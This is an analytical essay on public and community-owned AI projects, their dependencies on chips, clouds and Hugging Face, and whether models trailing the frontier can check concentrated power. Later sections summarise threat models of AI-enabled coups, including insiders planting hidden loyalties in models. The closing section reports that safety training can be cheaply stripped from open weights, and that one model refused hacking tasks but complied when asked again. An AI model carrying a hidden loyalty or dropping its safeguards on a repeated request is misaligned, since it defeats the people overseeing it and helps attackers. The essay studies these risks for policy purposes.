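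This is real control, but over a tiny service. Covering the monthly cost of Public AI's Zurich chips would take roughly 2,750 members paying $15 each. A member who pays $5 and uses the whole credit gets more than they put in, and the cooperative says its prices will have to change as use grows. Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes a larger version, a shared service that universities would own and govern together. He proposed it after his own university signed a ChatGPT contract with, he says, almost no consultation. Discussions about the proposal continue.

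Current AI has far more money. The nonprofit began at a Paris summit in February 2025 with €100 million from the French government. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026 and that the target is $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes Current AI as a public option for AI, free to anyone, as the web was. In July 2026 it published a map of open-source AI that includes 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects from 228 organisations (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*).

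Current AI's AI Potluck project tries to combine them. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes an easy-to-use product made entirely from open-source components. It was still an early test version, alpha 0.2, at the end of October, and Apertus 1.5 is among the models it uses, according to Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren*. Despite the slogan's claim of public ownership, the right to copy open-source components doesn't give the public a vote on what the project does next.

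### Work that a trailing model can do

Small languages are a good case for trailing models, because the leading companies have little reason to collect text in them. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German, compared with an estimated 10% for current models. Sweden's public research institute trained GPT-SW3 because early versions of ChatGPT did badly in Nordic languages. Training on some text in a language doesn't guarantee that a model will speak it well, and the leading models may improve in these languages, but a community can hold material that companies don't have.

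Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori broadcaster in rural New Zealand, collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes how the broadcaster bought graphics chips at half price and trained its own model with open-source tools. Te Hiku also wrote a licence to prevent others from using the recordings against the community. People were presumably more willing to record themselves for a Māori organisation than for a technology company, so community ownership probably helped produce the data as well as protect it.

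The most capable model may not be an option for sensitive records. A migration office that can't send asylum papers to an American company has to choose between a weaker model and doing the work by hand. Community ownership doesn't guarantee confidentiality, however. Graze's developers built co/core, a cooperative exchange that runs AI on members' idle computers, and they warn people not to trust it with confidential work. A hospital needs to know who can read the data, whoever owns the service.

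Some research requires access to a model's training data. A scientist who wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had already seen it has to search that data, which isn't possible with a closed model, however capable. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly for this reason. Its Leslie Teo acknowledges that developers who publish their data can't use some of the material that others train on, which makes their models weaker. Teams that need to inspect a model accept this drawback, but a company that only wants good answers has no reason to.

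A trailing model can also help protect users against losing a supplier. One example is the June 2026 interruption to Anthropic's Fable 5. Another began when SpaceX bought the parent company of Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, and OpenAI responded by announcing that Cursor would lose access to its models from November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), OpenAI did this because it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. Programmers who rely on Cursor had no say in this. Those who could fall back on an open model would keep some help, though it might be much worse for programming.

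### Work where the lag hurts

Apertus is weakest at programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy, which otherwise recommends the model, says it also trails other open-weight models at agent work, such as comparing flights and then booking one. A small gap in quality can matter a lot in long tasks because each step is another chance to fail. If a single wrong step ruins a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about 36% of the time.

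| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

For a one-step job such as translating a letter, the weaker model makes four more mistakes in a hundred than the stronger one, and a clerk who checks every letter can correct them. For a 20-step job, it fails nearly two times in three. The table exaggerates the difference because real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, but it shows why a public body might sensibly use Apertus for its letters and still buy a better model for its software.

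Services that answer the public without a human check are also risky. If ZüriCityGPT gives someone the wrong deadline for a tax form, nobody at the city may notice. Some of these errors come from the software around the model and are cheaper to fix. Liip's tool gave an inaccurate figure for Zurich's population partly because its search component hadn't found the latest source. Better search would help without a new model, and it is the sort of upkeep Tan and colleagues want public money to cover.

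General chat is hard for a public service because people can easily compare it with ChatGPT, and many will pick whichever gives the better answer. Eamonn Maguire, who runs AI at Proton, told Moneycab that a home-grown model has to be competitive or people won't use it. Proton's assistant Lumo makes Apertus 1.5 available to millions of users, which is a far better test of public demand than download counts.

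### From chips to websites

Nvidia is the hardest supplier to replace. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest semiconductor plan, says in Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* that Europe has no alternative to Nvidia because American companies almost completely dominate chip design. Public AI's Zurich machines used Nvidia's A100 chips. Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, gets computing power from Google as well as Nvidia, according to Schneier on Security.

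Nvidia or the US government could block a university's next order of chips but could not shut down the machines it already runs, so the harm from a cut-off would be gradual.

Public AI has reduced its need for graphics chips by running smaller public models, including the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus, on ordinary Intel processors. More companies make such processors than make graphics chips, and many institutions already own servers that contain them. However, the 8-billion-weight version is less capable than the 70-billion-weight one. Intel is also American, so the change reduces dependence on Nvidia but still leaves the US government with leverage.

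Public AI also depends on a commercial cloud provider. Its *Become an Inference Partner* invited organisations to show that open AI could work "outside the orbit of big tech". Yet Amazon supplied much of the launch capacity, and every conversation from the Zurich machines carried a line naming AWS. The engineers also used Amazon's tools to sign users in, send email and filter out abuse. When the credits ran out, they moved to Intel-based machines, also at AWS. Keeping the servers in Zurich helps with Swiss data rules, but a 2018 US law lets the authorities demand data that an American company stores abroad.

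Public AI also used hosts other than Amazon. At times it sent a large share of its traffic to Exoscale, which it describes as a partner in Austria, and to the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. Without Amazon it would probably have become slower and lost some functions, but it could have rebuilt them. Its developers use open software that works on other companies' machines, so Public AI depends on Amazon more because of money and convenience than because of technical lock-in.

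The Inference Cooperative uses Swiss servers and European providers, and Schneider presents it as an alternative to the race between the United States and China. But its legal home is Metagov, an American nonprofit that he helps to lead. A US order that barred foreigners from using certain models could bind Metagov as the June order bound Anthropic. In October 2025 Public AI also named Metagov as its legal sponsor, and Joshua Tan works there too. The two services have different machines, models and rules, but the same small group of people helped set up both, a weakness that a list of suppliers would not show.

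The cooperative also depends on Chinese companies for most of its weights. The licences determine whether it may keep using the copies it has. Tan and colleagues warn that Meta can revoke its Llama licence. Apertus uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and which the developers can't revoke for anyone who follows its terms. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the cooperative could move its members to Apertus and the other public models it already offers. The service would be weaker, but members would know much more about the models' training data.

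Finding and sharing models depends on a single website, Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models and has 18 million developers as users. Apertus's four million downloads took place there, and users can also reach Public AI's service directly through the site. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Commenters answered that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

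NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, says that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The department has also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. If the Hugging Face deal closes, public projects that train their own models could depend on Nvidia for their chips, the software that schedules their work and the site where they publish their models.

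Huang's promise depends on who leads Nvidia. He resigned in mid-November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported worries that his successor might be less committed to open models. Nvidia brought him back eleven days later, after pressure from the White House, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*. For a European ministry that relies on Nvidia, the White House's interest in who runs the company may matter more than the promise.

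Of all these dependencies, the one on Hugging Face is the easiest to reduce. The large Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk, and universities could keep copies of the most important open models on their own sites. It would be harder to replace Hugging Face as the place where developers look for new models, compare them and find the tools to run them. A small project that left the site would lose much of its audience.

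### Linux and the case against openness

Public infrastructure can also end up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. Kostakis and Tympas recall that volunteers in the 1990s hoped Linux, the free operating system, would spread power more evenly because anyone could use and change it. Linux succeeded beyond almost anyone's expectations, and the largest technology companies built their businesses on it, while many of the volunteers earned nothing directly from their work.

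Linux weakened the power of Microsoft and other sellers of server operating systems, because companies could use a free one instead, as the young Google did. But the profits moved to companies that had data centres and customers, which Linux didn't make any cheaper to acquire. Something similar could happen with AI if free models became good enough for most work. The money would go to the companies that own the chips, the clouds and the popular applications.

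David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader version of this argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. In their view this doesn't make the industry more democratic, because few organisations besides large companies have the resources to build a large model from scratch and run it for many people. Openness can even strengthen those companies. A firm that gives away a programming tool can make its own way of working the standard and benefit when outsiders improve the tool for free. They also argue that companies use the language of openness to resist regulation.

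Several events since then fit their account. Mint reports that in July 2026 Huang shared a letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, asking the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. Google DeepMind and Salesforce help to fund Current AI, which says it is building an alternative to private companies' models. Bdeir says these backers are funders who don't expect a return, and the French state is the founding donor. But a project that relies on large companies' goodwill may hesitate to support, say, a law against them. Tan and colleagues themselves note that public money for running open models would benefit Meta, because cheaper inference leaves more profit for companies that sell applications.

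Alicja Peszkowska replies to the three critics in *AI and the Commons* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future. She agrees with most of their diagnosis and with their complaint that companies call restricted models open, but she wants to preserve openness, which she says can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. Open Future calls this the paradox of open. It proposes supporting open models with public institutions and resources, including computing power that researchers can use and shared datasets they can trust.

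The two positions are close, since Widder and his co-authors object mainly to the idea that openness is enough. Neither settles whether public money would change who benefits, and so far it has done so only in part. Public AI gives people free access to models that commercial hosts tended to ignore. It also gave Amazon a customer, and AWS now presents the design as one that other public AI projects could copy. If Public AI had spent the same effort on machines at Jülich or in a Swiss university, more of the benefit would have stayed in public hands, but the service would probably have opened later.

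Another answer is to set rules on use. Te Hiku Media licenses its recordings on conditions that a company would have to break to misuse them. A public model could similarly be free for schools and small firms while large companies paid for it. This would reduce the subsidy to the leading companies, but it would also make the model less open, and the developers would have to catch anyone who ignored the terms. Apertus, by contrast, is available to Amazon and Google on the same terms as to a school.

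### Which kinds of power this checks

The strongest claim for trailing models is that they can reduce the power of companies and governments to cut off access. An office that runs its own copy of Apertus on its own servers can keep using it for translation no matter what OpenAI, Amazon or the White House decides. People who use Public AI's website are protected against a decision by OpenAI or Anthropic, but less so against an American order that reached Amazon. An institution in the position of the International Criminal Court would therefore need its own machines or a European host for a public model to give it much independence.

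A free public website hardly affects prices because it is only one more small host of open models. A public service for universities across a whole country might affect them more, since it would take customers that the companies want.

These projects have some effect on the direction of development. Te Hiku's speech model and AI Singapore's adapted versions of Apertus serve people whom the leading companies served badly. The projects are still a weak check on those companies, because 70 known deployments are too few to influence what OpenAI builds. Kostakis and Tympas suggest that governments should favour community-run projects when they buy AI. If enough public offices required open training data, for example, companies that wanted their business would have a reason to publish more, whether or not Apertus ever caught up.

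Public infrastructure does less to check power over politics and force, and it may create some of its own. Public AI's site uses national system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for Switzerland and Singapore, and Public AI says communities should decide what goes into them. A less trustworthy government could use the same feature to influence what citizens read about an election. Tan and colleagues recognise the danger of political capture but consider it smaller than the danger of having no alternative to private companies. Open code provides some protection, because users who dislike the official instructions can run Apertus without them on their own machine, if they can afford one.

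## Can a trailing project matter when power comes from having the most capable AI?

Power over politics and force is the hardest kind for a weaker system to check. If a company or government uses the best AI to sway elections, break into networks or fight, a community project with an older model and a few servers has almost no chance of stopping it. The project can still do work that requires AI of a certain standard but gains nothing from a better model. It can also make it easier for hospitals, courts and officials to refuse a stronger actor's demands.

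### The sceptical argument

A strong version of the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will do most of the work on which economic, political and military power depends.
2. Decisive power will therefore go to whoever has the best AI and the most compute to run it.
3. Community projects will have neither.
4. A project that has neither cannot affect who holds decisive power.

It follows that community projects cannot affect who holds that power.

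Few supporters of open AI dispute that their projects will trail. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a well-funded open research commons, but accepts that its budget won't match those of the largest labs. Alex Chalmers, in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, cites Karl Marx's argument against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that a change of owner can't decentralise production if the process itself requires centralisation. Training a frontier model is that kind of process, because it takes huge numbers of chips working together. Even a frontier lab owned by its users would concentrate power, and they would have to stop an organised minority from taking it over.

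The other premises are easier to doubt. The claim that AI will do most of the work that power depends on is a forecast. The best AI brings decisive power in some activities and very little in others. People also regularly influence actors more powerful than they are, as unions do with employers.

### What a lag and a small budget cost

One way to describe a model's ability is to find the longest job it completes about half the time, and count the hours a skilled person would need for that job. Assume that this length doubles every four months, both for the leader and for everyone behind it. Then

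trailing model's task length = leading model's task length × ½^(lag in months ÷ 4).

A project 12 months behind has three doublings still to make, so its model handles tasks an eighth as long.

| Lag | Task length compared with the leader's | If the leader manages 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 32 hours |
| 8 months | 1/4 | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 8 hours |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1 hour |

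On this assumption, the best open-weight models, three to six months behind, handle tasks about 60% to 35% as long as the leader's. Fully open models, perhaps two years behind, are in the bottom row. The gap would be much smaller if task length doubled every seven months instead. A project two years behind would then handle tasks about an eleventh as long as the leader's.

A model limited to tasks a sixty-fourth as long as those a frontier model handles may be more than a sixty-fourth as useful. People can sometimes split a 64-hour job into 64 one-hour pieces, give each piece to the weaker model and put the results together. This works well for translating an archive but badly for designing a complicated program, where each piece depends on the others.

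Publishing weights can remove the lag but not the difference in compute. A community project with an exact copy of the leader's model and a hundredth of the leader's compute can run a hundredth as many copies at the same speed, say 10,000 against a million. If each copy can test 100 possible drug molecules a day, the leader tests a billion molecules in 10 days, while the project needs 1,000 days. Ten such projects working together would still need 100 days.

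How much this matters in a struggle for power depends on how strongly the struggle rewards the bigger side. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests of this kind:

chance of winning = aʳ ÷ (aʳ + bʳ),

where a and b are the two sides' resources and r measures how decisive an advantage is. With a hundredth of its rival's resources, a community project wins about 9% of the time if r is 0.5, 1% if r is 1, and 0.01% if r is 2. The sceptic's second premise amounts to a claim that r will be high for political and military power. Nobody has measured r for a contest fought with advanced AI, so this is one of the main points on which the argument turns.

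Joining one of the big contenders helps very little. If two rivals have 100 units each and the project adds its one unit to one of them, that side's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.2% when r is 1, and to about 50.5% when r is 2. In a direct contest, the sceptic's conclusion is very nearly right, even when the rivals are evenly matched.

### Models the public can't use

Community projects are probably further behind than the published lags suggest, because companies withhold some of their strongest systems. Those lags are measured from the day customers get the leading model, which may be months after the company began using it.

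Suppose a leading company finishes a model in January and releases it in February, and a trailing project matches it in June. The public lag is four months and the real lag is five. If the company had waited until May to release the model, the public lag would have been one month, but the project would be no closer. Longer secrecy can therefore make trailing projects look as if they are catching up. Suppose also that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months. If a project is four months behind a public model that is itself four months behind the company's internal model, it can handle tasks half as long as the public model can, but a quarter as long as the internal model can.

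Anthropic has already restricted models in this way. In 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model to help them defend software. Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, also went only to selected partners. A benchmark of general ability might show no difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only the partners could use the full cyber capability. The lag therefore depends on whose access is being compared, as well as on the date.

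Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, and a company that barely uses a model it withholds gains little power from it. But outsiders usually can't tell how much a company uses an unreleased model, or for what.

### Contests and fixed requirements

In a contest, such as a lawsuit, only relative strength counts. Some tasks instead require a fixed level of ability, and once a model reaches that level, someone else's better model doesn't affect the result.

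The lag in the table is a permanent disadvantage in a contest, but it only delays a project in meeting a fixed requirement. Suppose a council needs a model that can do eight-hour tasks, and a project two years behind the leader has one that can do one-hour tasks. After a year at the assumed pace, the project's model can do eight-hour tasks, which is enough for the council. The leader's model has meanwhile gone from 64 hours to 512, so the project is no better placed to compete with it.

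Most important uses of AI contain some of each.

| Activity | Part with a fixed requirement | Part that is a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | Translating letters, handling routine applications | Auditing companies whose accountants have better AI |
| Scientific research | Finding a treatment that works | Racing for a patent, or for better AI |
| Persuasion | Giving voters accurate information | Winning over undecided voters before a rival does |
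| Cyber defence | Installing known fixes, keeping backups | Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does |
| Military use | Maintenance schedules, supplies | Finding and hitting targets while avoiding attack |

Public administration has the largest share of tasks whose requirements stay fixed as other countries' AI improves, since a resident's benefits don't shrink because another country has a better model. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast says that middle powers need "sufficiently good access to sufficiently good AI" to reorganise government and business around it. The guest means access to frontier models, but "sufficiently" implies a standard that trailing models could eventually meet. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, likewise argues that countries unable to build frontier models can still compete, because most of the economic and strategic value will come from using and adapting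 AI. This argument is stronger for prosperity than for power, because a country could run excellent public services on a trailing model and still be unable to protect them from a hostile state with a stronger one.

A vaccine discovered with a weaker model protects people just as well. Konwinski adds that scarcity can push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the big labs overlook. This may happen, but the leading labs can also use published discoveries, and they have more compute to apply them.

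Extra capability may add less than one would expect even in persuasion, which looks like a pure contest. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of different sizes write messages about ten American political issues and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. The biggest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The study used single written messages, and newer models may gain more from long personal conversations. Control of the channel may also matter more than skill. A company whose assistant millions of people consult every day can influence them by choosing what the assistant mentions, and a community project with a few thousand users can't reach most of those people to reply.

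Cyber defence is closer to a contest. Picture a program with 100 flaws, of which the defender's trailing model finds and fixes 90. If the attacker's stronger model can find 98, including all of those 90, it has eight ways in and needs only one. Defenders can compensate with good backups, or by cutting a critical machine off from the internet. (Whether releasing a model helps attackers more than defenders is a separate question.)

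Military use is the clearest contest of the five, but a weaker side can still be a check without winning if it makes attacking it not worthwhile. Its ability to do that depends on drones, shells and terrain as well as software, which helps a small country with an army and a trailing model. A cooperative has no army, so its most plausible military contribution is to supply AI to a government that has one.

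### When the leader uses its lead to extend it

AI research is the contest that matters most to the sceptic, because a company that wins it gets stronger in all the others. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and one company's lead grows quickly. A post on the forum LessWrong calls it "untenable" to leave open-source AI out of such scenarios, which treat almost all the important effects of AI as coming from closed models run by one or two labs and governments. If open models trail by a year, the public would have the frontier capabilities of early 2028 by early 2029. Its author asks what would make those models irrelevant.

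Faster research is one possible mechanism. If a leader's AI tripled the speed of its progress, the leader would double its task length nine times in a year, while a follower at the old speed would do so three times. A project that began the year with an eighth of the leader's task length would end it with 1/512 of the leader's. As the post says, the project would have the capabilities the leader had a year earlier, but those capabilities would count for far less in a contest.

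This result holds only if the follower doesn't speed up. In practice, followers copy methods and use AI in their own research, and if everyone speeds up equally, the ratio stays the same. The leader's research could also slow down once it runs short of chips or experiments. The post is right that scenario writers should include open models, and its question is useful for tasks with a fixed requirement. If an open model a year behind can help a court detect forged evidence, the court benefits no matter how far ahead the leader is, at least until somebody uses the leader's model to make better forgeries.

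### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century, so a company or government that ignored the public entirely would soon be in trouble.

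If AI can do the same work more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Wages fall as a share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-rich states, which can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of the elite without taxing the population much. Soldiers and officials also lose the power to refuse orders when machines replace them.

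Nobody has to intend this outcome. Firms that insist on human managers lose to firms that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of their defences fear those that have automated them. Each change makes the next one easier, because companies enriched by AI can lobby for rules that favour more of it. Even sensible remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for money while it no longer depends on them.

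Community ownership would change some of this. If a cooperative of 100 translators refuses to automate, cheaper competitors take its customers. If it automates, its members could live on the profits and would keep their votes, so they would be better off than translators who lost their jobs. Their income also wouldn't depend on a government's goodwill. But nobody would need them as translators any more, and their remaining influence would come from owning the business.

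Owners may not keep their influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners of a trailing model could lose ground in the same way if faster-growing companies outbid them for chips, electricity and land. Influence also depends on size. If cooperatives produced a third of a country's taxable output, its government would have to listen to their members. The cooperative digital economy is far smaller, with 0.3% of the world's online workers.

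A community could also run what Kulveit and colleagues call AI delegates, systems that represent a person's interests in dealings too fast or complex for the person to follow. A trailing model might do well at reading every planning application and warning residents about the ones that affect them, because that task doesn't get harder as frontier models improve. Residents have good reason to want the delegate on a server they control, because a company that sells AI to property developers might prefer a less diligent one. But if the delegate has to negotiate with the developers' own AI, how well it does depends on how capable it is relative to theirs.

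The account relies on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, and nobody has tested it on an economy where AI does most of the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If the frontier stalled for two years, a project two years behind could catch up, and institutions would have more time to adapt.

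People can delegate work to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Community AI mainly helps with replacement. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers and runs entirely on one company's model can vote to change course but has no means of doing so. If it has kept a few experienced staff and a public model that handles routine cases, it can act on the vote. In this way, a mediocre model can preserve human influence, provided that officials still want to use it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

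### AI-enabled coups

A coup could cause the same loss of influence more quickly. Seizing a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to take over the Soviet government, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation and let a very small group, or even one person, take power in an established democracy.

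"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader, leaving nobody who might refuse an illegal order. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that goes undetected as governments and armies adopt them. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

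Community ownership would do almost nothing to check an obedient AI army, because the army wouldn't be running the community's models. Laws on what military systems may do, and people with the authority to stop those systems, would matter much more.

A trailing project could help more with secret loyalties. A fully open model comes with its training data and code, so opposition parties and foreign experts can look for signs of tampering without the developer's permission. They might still miss a well-hidden loyalty, but outsiders can't attempt such a search on a closed model. But an army wants the strongest model available. A defence ministry that chose a fully open model two years behind the frontier would be safer from its own supplier but weaker against a foreign enemy. This trade-off is more attractive for police records, court administration or tax collection, where the government isn't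 trying to beat a rival army.

A trailing model is a poor remedy for exclusive access, the danger closest to the sceptic's argument. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar proposed giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliament or supreme court with the same model as the president could spot a plot or check a legal pretext with equal skill. That access requires an arrangement with the frontier companies, or control over them, and a cooperative running last year's model can't provide it.

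Hadshar also wants AI tools that help people make sense of events, and trailing models may be good enough for some of these. Journalists could run one on their own machines to search thousands of military purchase records for an unexplained order of drones, without relying on a company that supplies the same army. But if conspirators falsify the records with a better model, the journalists will probably fail to detect it.

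Machines that belong to many small groups are harder to seize or shut down than one data centre. After a takeover, newspapers and opposition lawyers might still have a working AI system even if the large companies had cut them off. This would help them organise and publish, but would do little to remove a ruler whose security forces no longer depended on people.

*the coup that arrived early*, a post on LessWrong, argues that with Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the coup report's warnings already apply. The restricted release does show that a company can withhold a powerful capability from nearly everyone. But Anthropic shared the model with several organisations for defensive work, which is quite different from one faction keeping it to seize power. The rest of the coup scenario would still have to happen.

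### Restraining a stronger actor

Courts restrain armies and regulators restrain banks without being stronger than them. Chalmers argues that institutions can restrain AI labs in the same way. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members think unsafe, an insurer can charge doctors more for using them, and a procurement officer can refuse to buy them. The labs then have to satisfy many separate bodies instead of winning over one regulator. Chalmers thinks community-run alternatives to the labs' models "will never match their capabilities". He also concedes that no number of licensing bodies, insurers and buyers can undo the concentration of power among the companies that build frontier models, but claims they can limit what the companies do with it.

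In a passage quoted in the newsletter post *taxi driver*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that people who equate regulation with concentration of power underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". He has an interest in how regulators treat Anthropic, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that safeguards can remain adequate while AI capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, if the safeguards had enough margin at the start.

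The best objection to Chalmers's essay comes from a reader, who argues in a comment on the Cosmos Institute site that medical boards and insurers push back only when the people inside them can withstand the consequences of refusing. If refusing would lose them referrals or invite retaliation, they will go along with whatever the company wants.

A trailing project can be useful here without being powerful. Suppose a hospital loses $100,000 a month when it switches off a company's AI assistant. If a public model can recover 80% of that value, switching off the assistant costs only $20,000 a month, and the hospital's board is much more likely to follow the licensing body's advice. The public model makes the hospital's refusal believable, as a fallback does in a negotiation, even if it is worse than the company's model at everything.

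Many independent users are also harder to control than one national buyer. If a company has 1,000 hospital customers of equal size, it can ignore one that leaves. If 300 leave because they follow the same medical standard, the company loses 30% of its hospital revenue and would have to persuade or pressure 300 boards to reverse the decision. A health ministry that bought for all 1,000 could threaten a bigger loss, and so might get better prices, but the company, or a president allied with it, would need to win over only one minister.

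Users can use this advantage only if they can switch providers. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) proposes a federation of small AI systems, each accountable to the community that uses it and connected to the others by open protocols. People could take their history with them when they switched providers, as they keep a phone number when they switch networks. The proposal draws on work by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford. Portability would help even people who never joined a community service, because their provider would know they could leave.

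Chalmers is sceptical that communities could run such a federation by themselves. He argues that they can't fund the compute, set the standards or settle disputes through voluntary agreement. He would instead have higher authorities enforce the rules that local groups can't. He cites the irrigators of Valencia in Spain, who manage their own canals while a water court settles disputes between them. His approach gives governments a role, but RadicalxChange's *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* warns that a state with sufficiently powerful AI would itself become an unaccountable power. It proposes that governments instead strengthen open models and help groups build valuable datasets of their own.

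These replies work only while the stronger actor needs something others can withhold. Frontier companies currently need customers, electricity, permits and the protection of courts. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who propose checks among people, states, enterprises and AI systems, say their scheme assumes a liberal democracy, and they leave authoritarian states for separate study. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, democracies could face the same problem as governments come to need fewer people and the people in licensing bodies and courts hand their work to AI.

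Community projects could slow that last change a little. A medical board that uses OpenAI's model to judge OpenAI's medical tools gives up some of its independence. It could instead run a public model on its own machines to check the evidence and keep doctors in charge of the decision. A trailing model would miss some faults that a frontier model would catch, so the board would do best to use both and have its doctors investigate whenever the two models' results differed.

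## Does community AI spread dangerous capabilities without reducing concentration?

A criminal can run a public model on their own machines as easily as a medical board can. Some critics of open AI conclude that projects behind the frontier are worse than useless, because they spread dangerous capabilities and leave the leading companies as strong as before. This is a serious objection to publishing models close to the frontier, but it is much weaker against community projects. Most of them run models that anyone can already download, or train models too weak to add much danger. A community can also own a model without publishing it.

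### The objection in four steps

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Criminals and hostile states therefore get whatever the model can do.
4. The leading companies keep their better models, their chips and their customers, so they are as powerful as before.

The first two steps are well supported. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. The House Homeland Security Committee and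 House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of undoing it at a few thousand dollars of compute for the latest model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

Only one person has to pay to remove a model's guardrails, because others can then download the modified copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, anyone can already download a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its guardrails. Some models hardly need their guardrails removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again.

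The third step depends on what the model can do. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a published DeepSeek model. The reports don't establish that the attacker needed that particular model.

The fourth step is too strong, because open-weight models have probably helped lower the price of ordinary AI work and given institutions a fallback. But companies published nearly all of those models. Power over politics and force depends much more on having the most capable systems, and the critics are close to right about that kind of power.

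### How far behind is open AI at hacking?

AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert. It also had them attack simulated computer networks. The attack it describes most fully has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI measured a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber tests.

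| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

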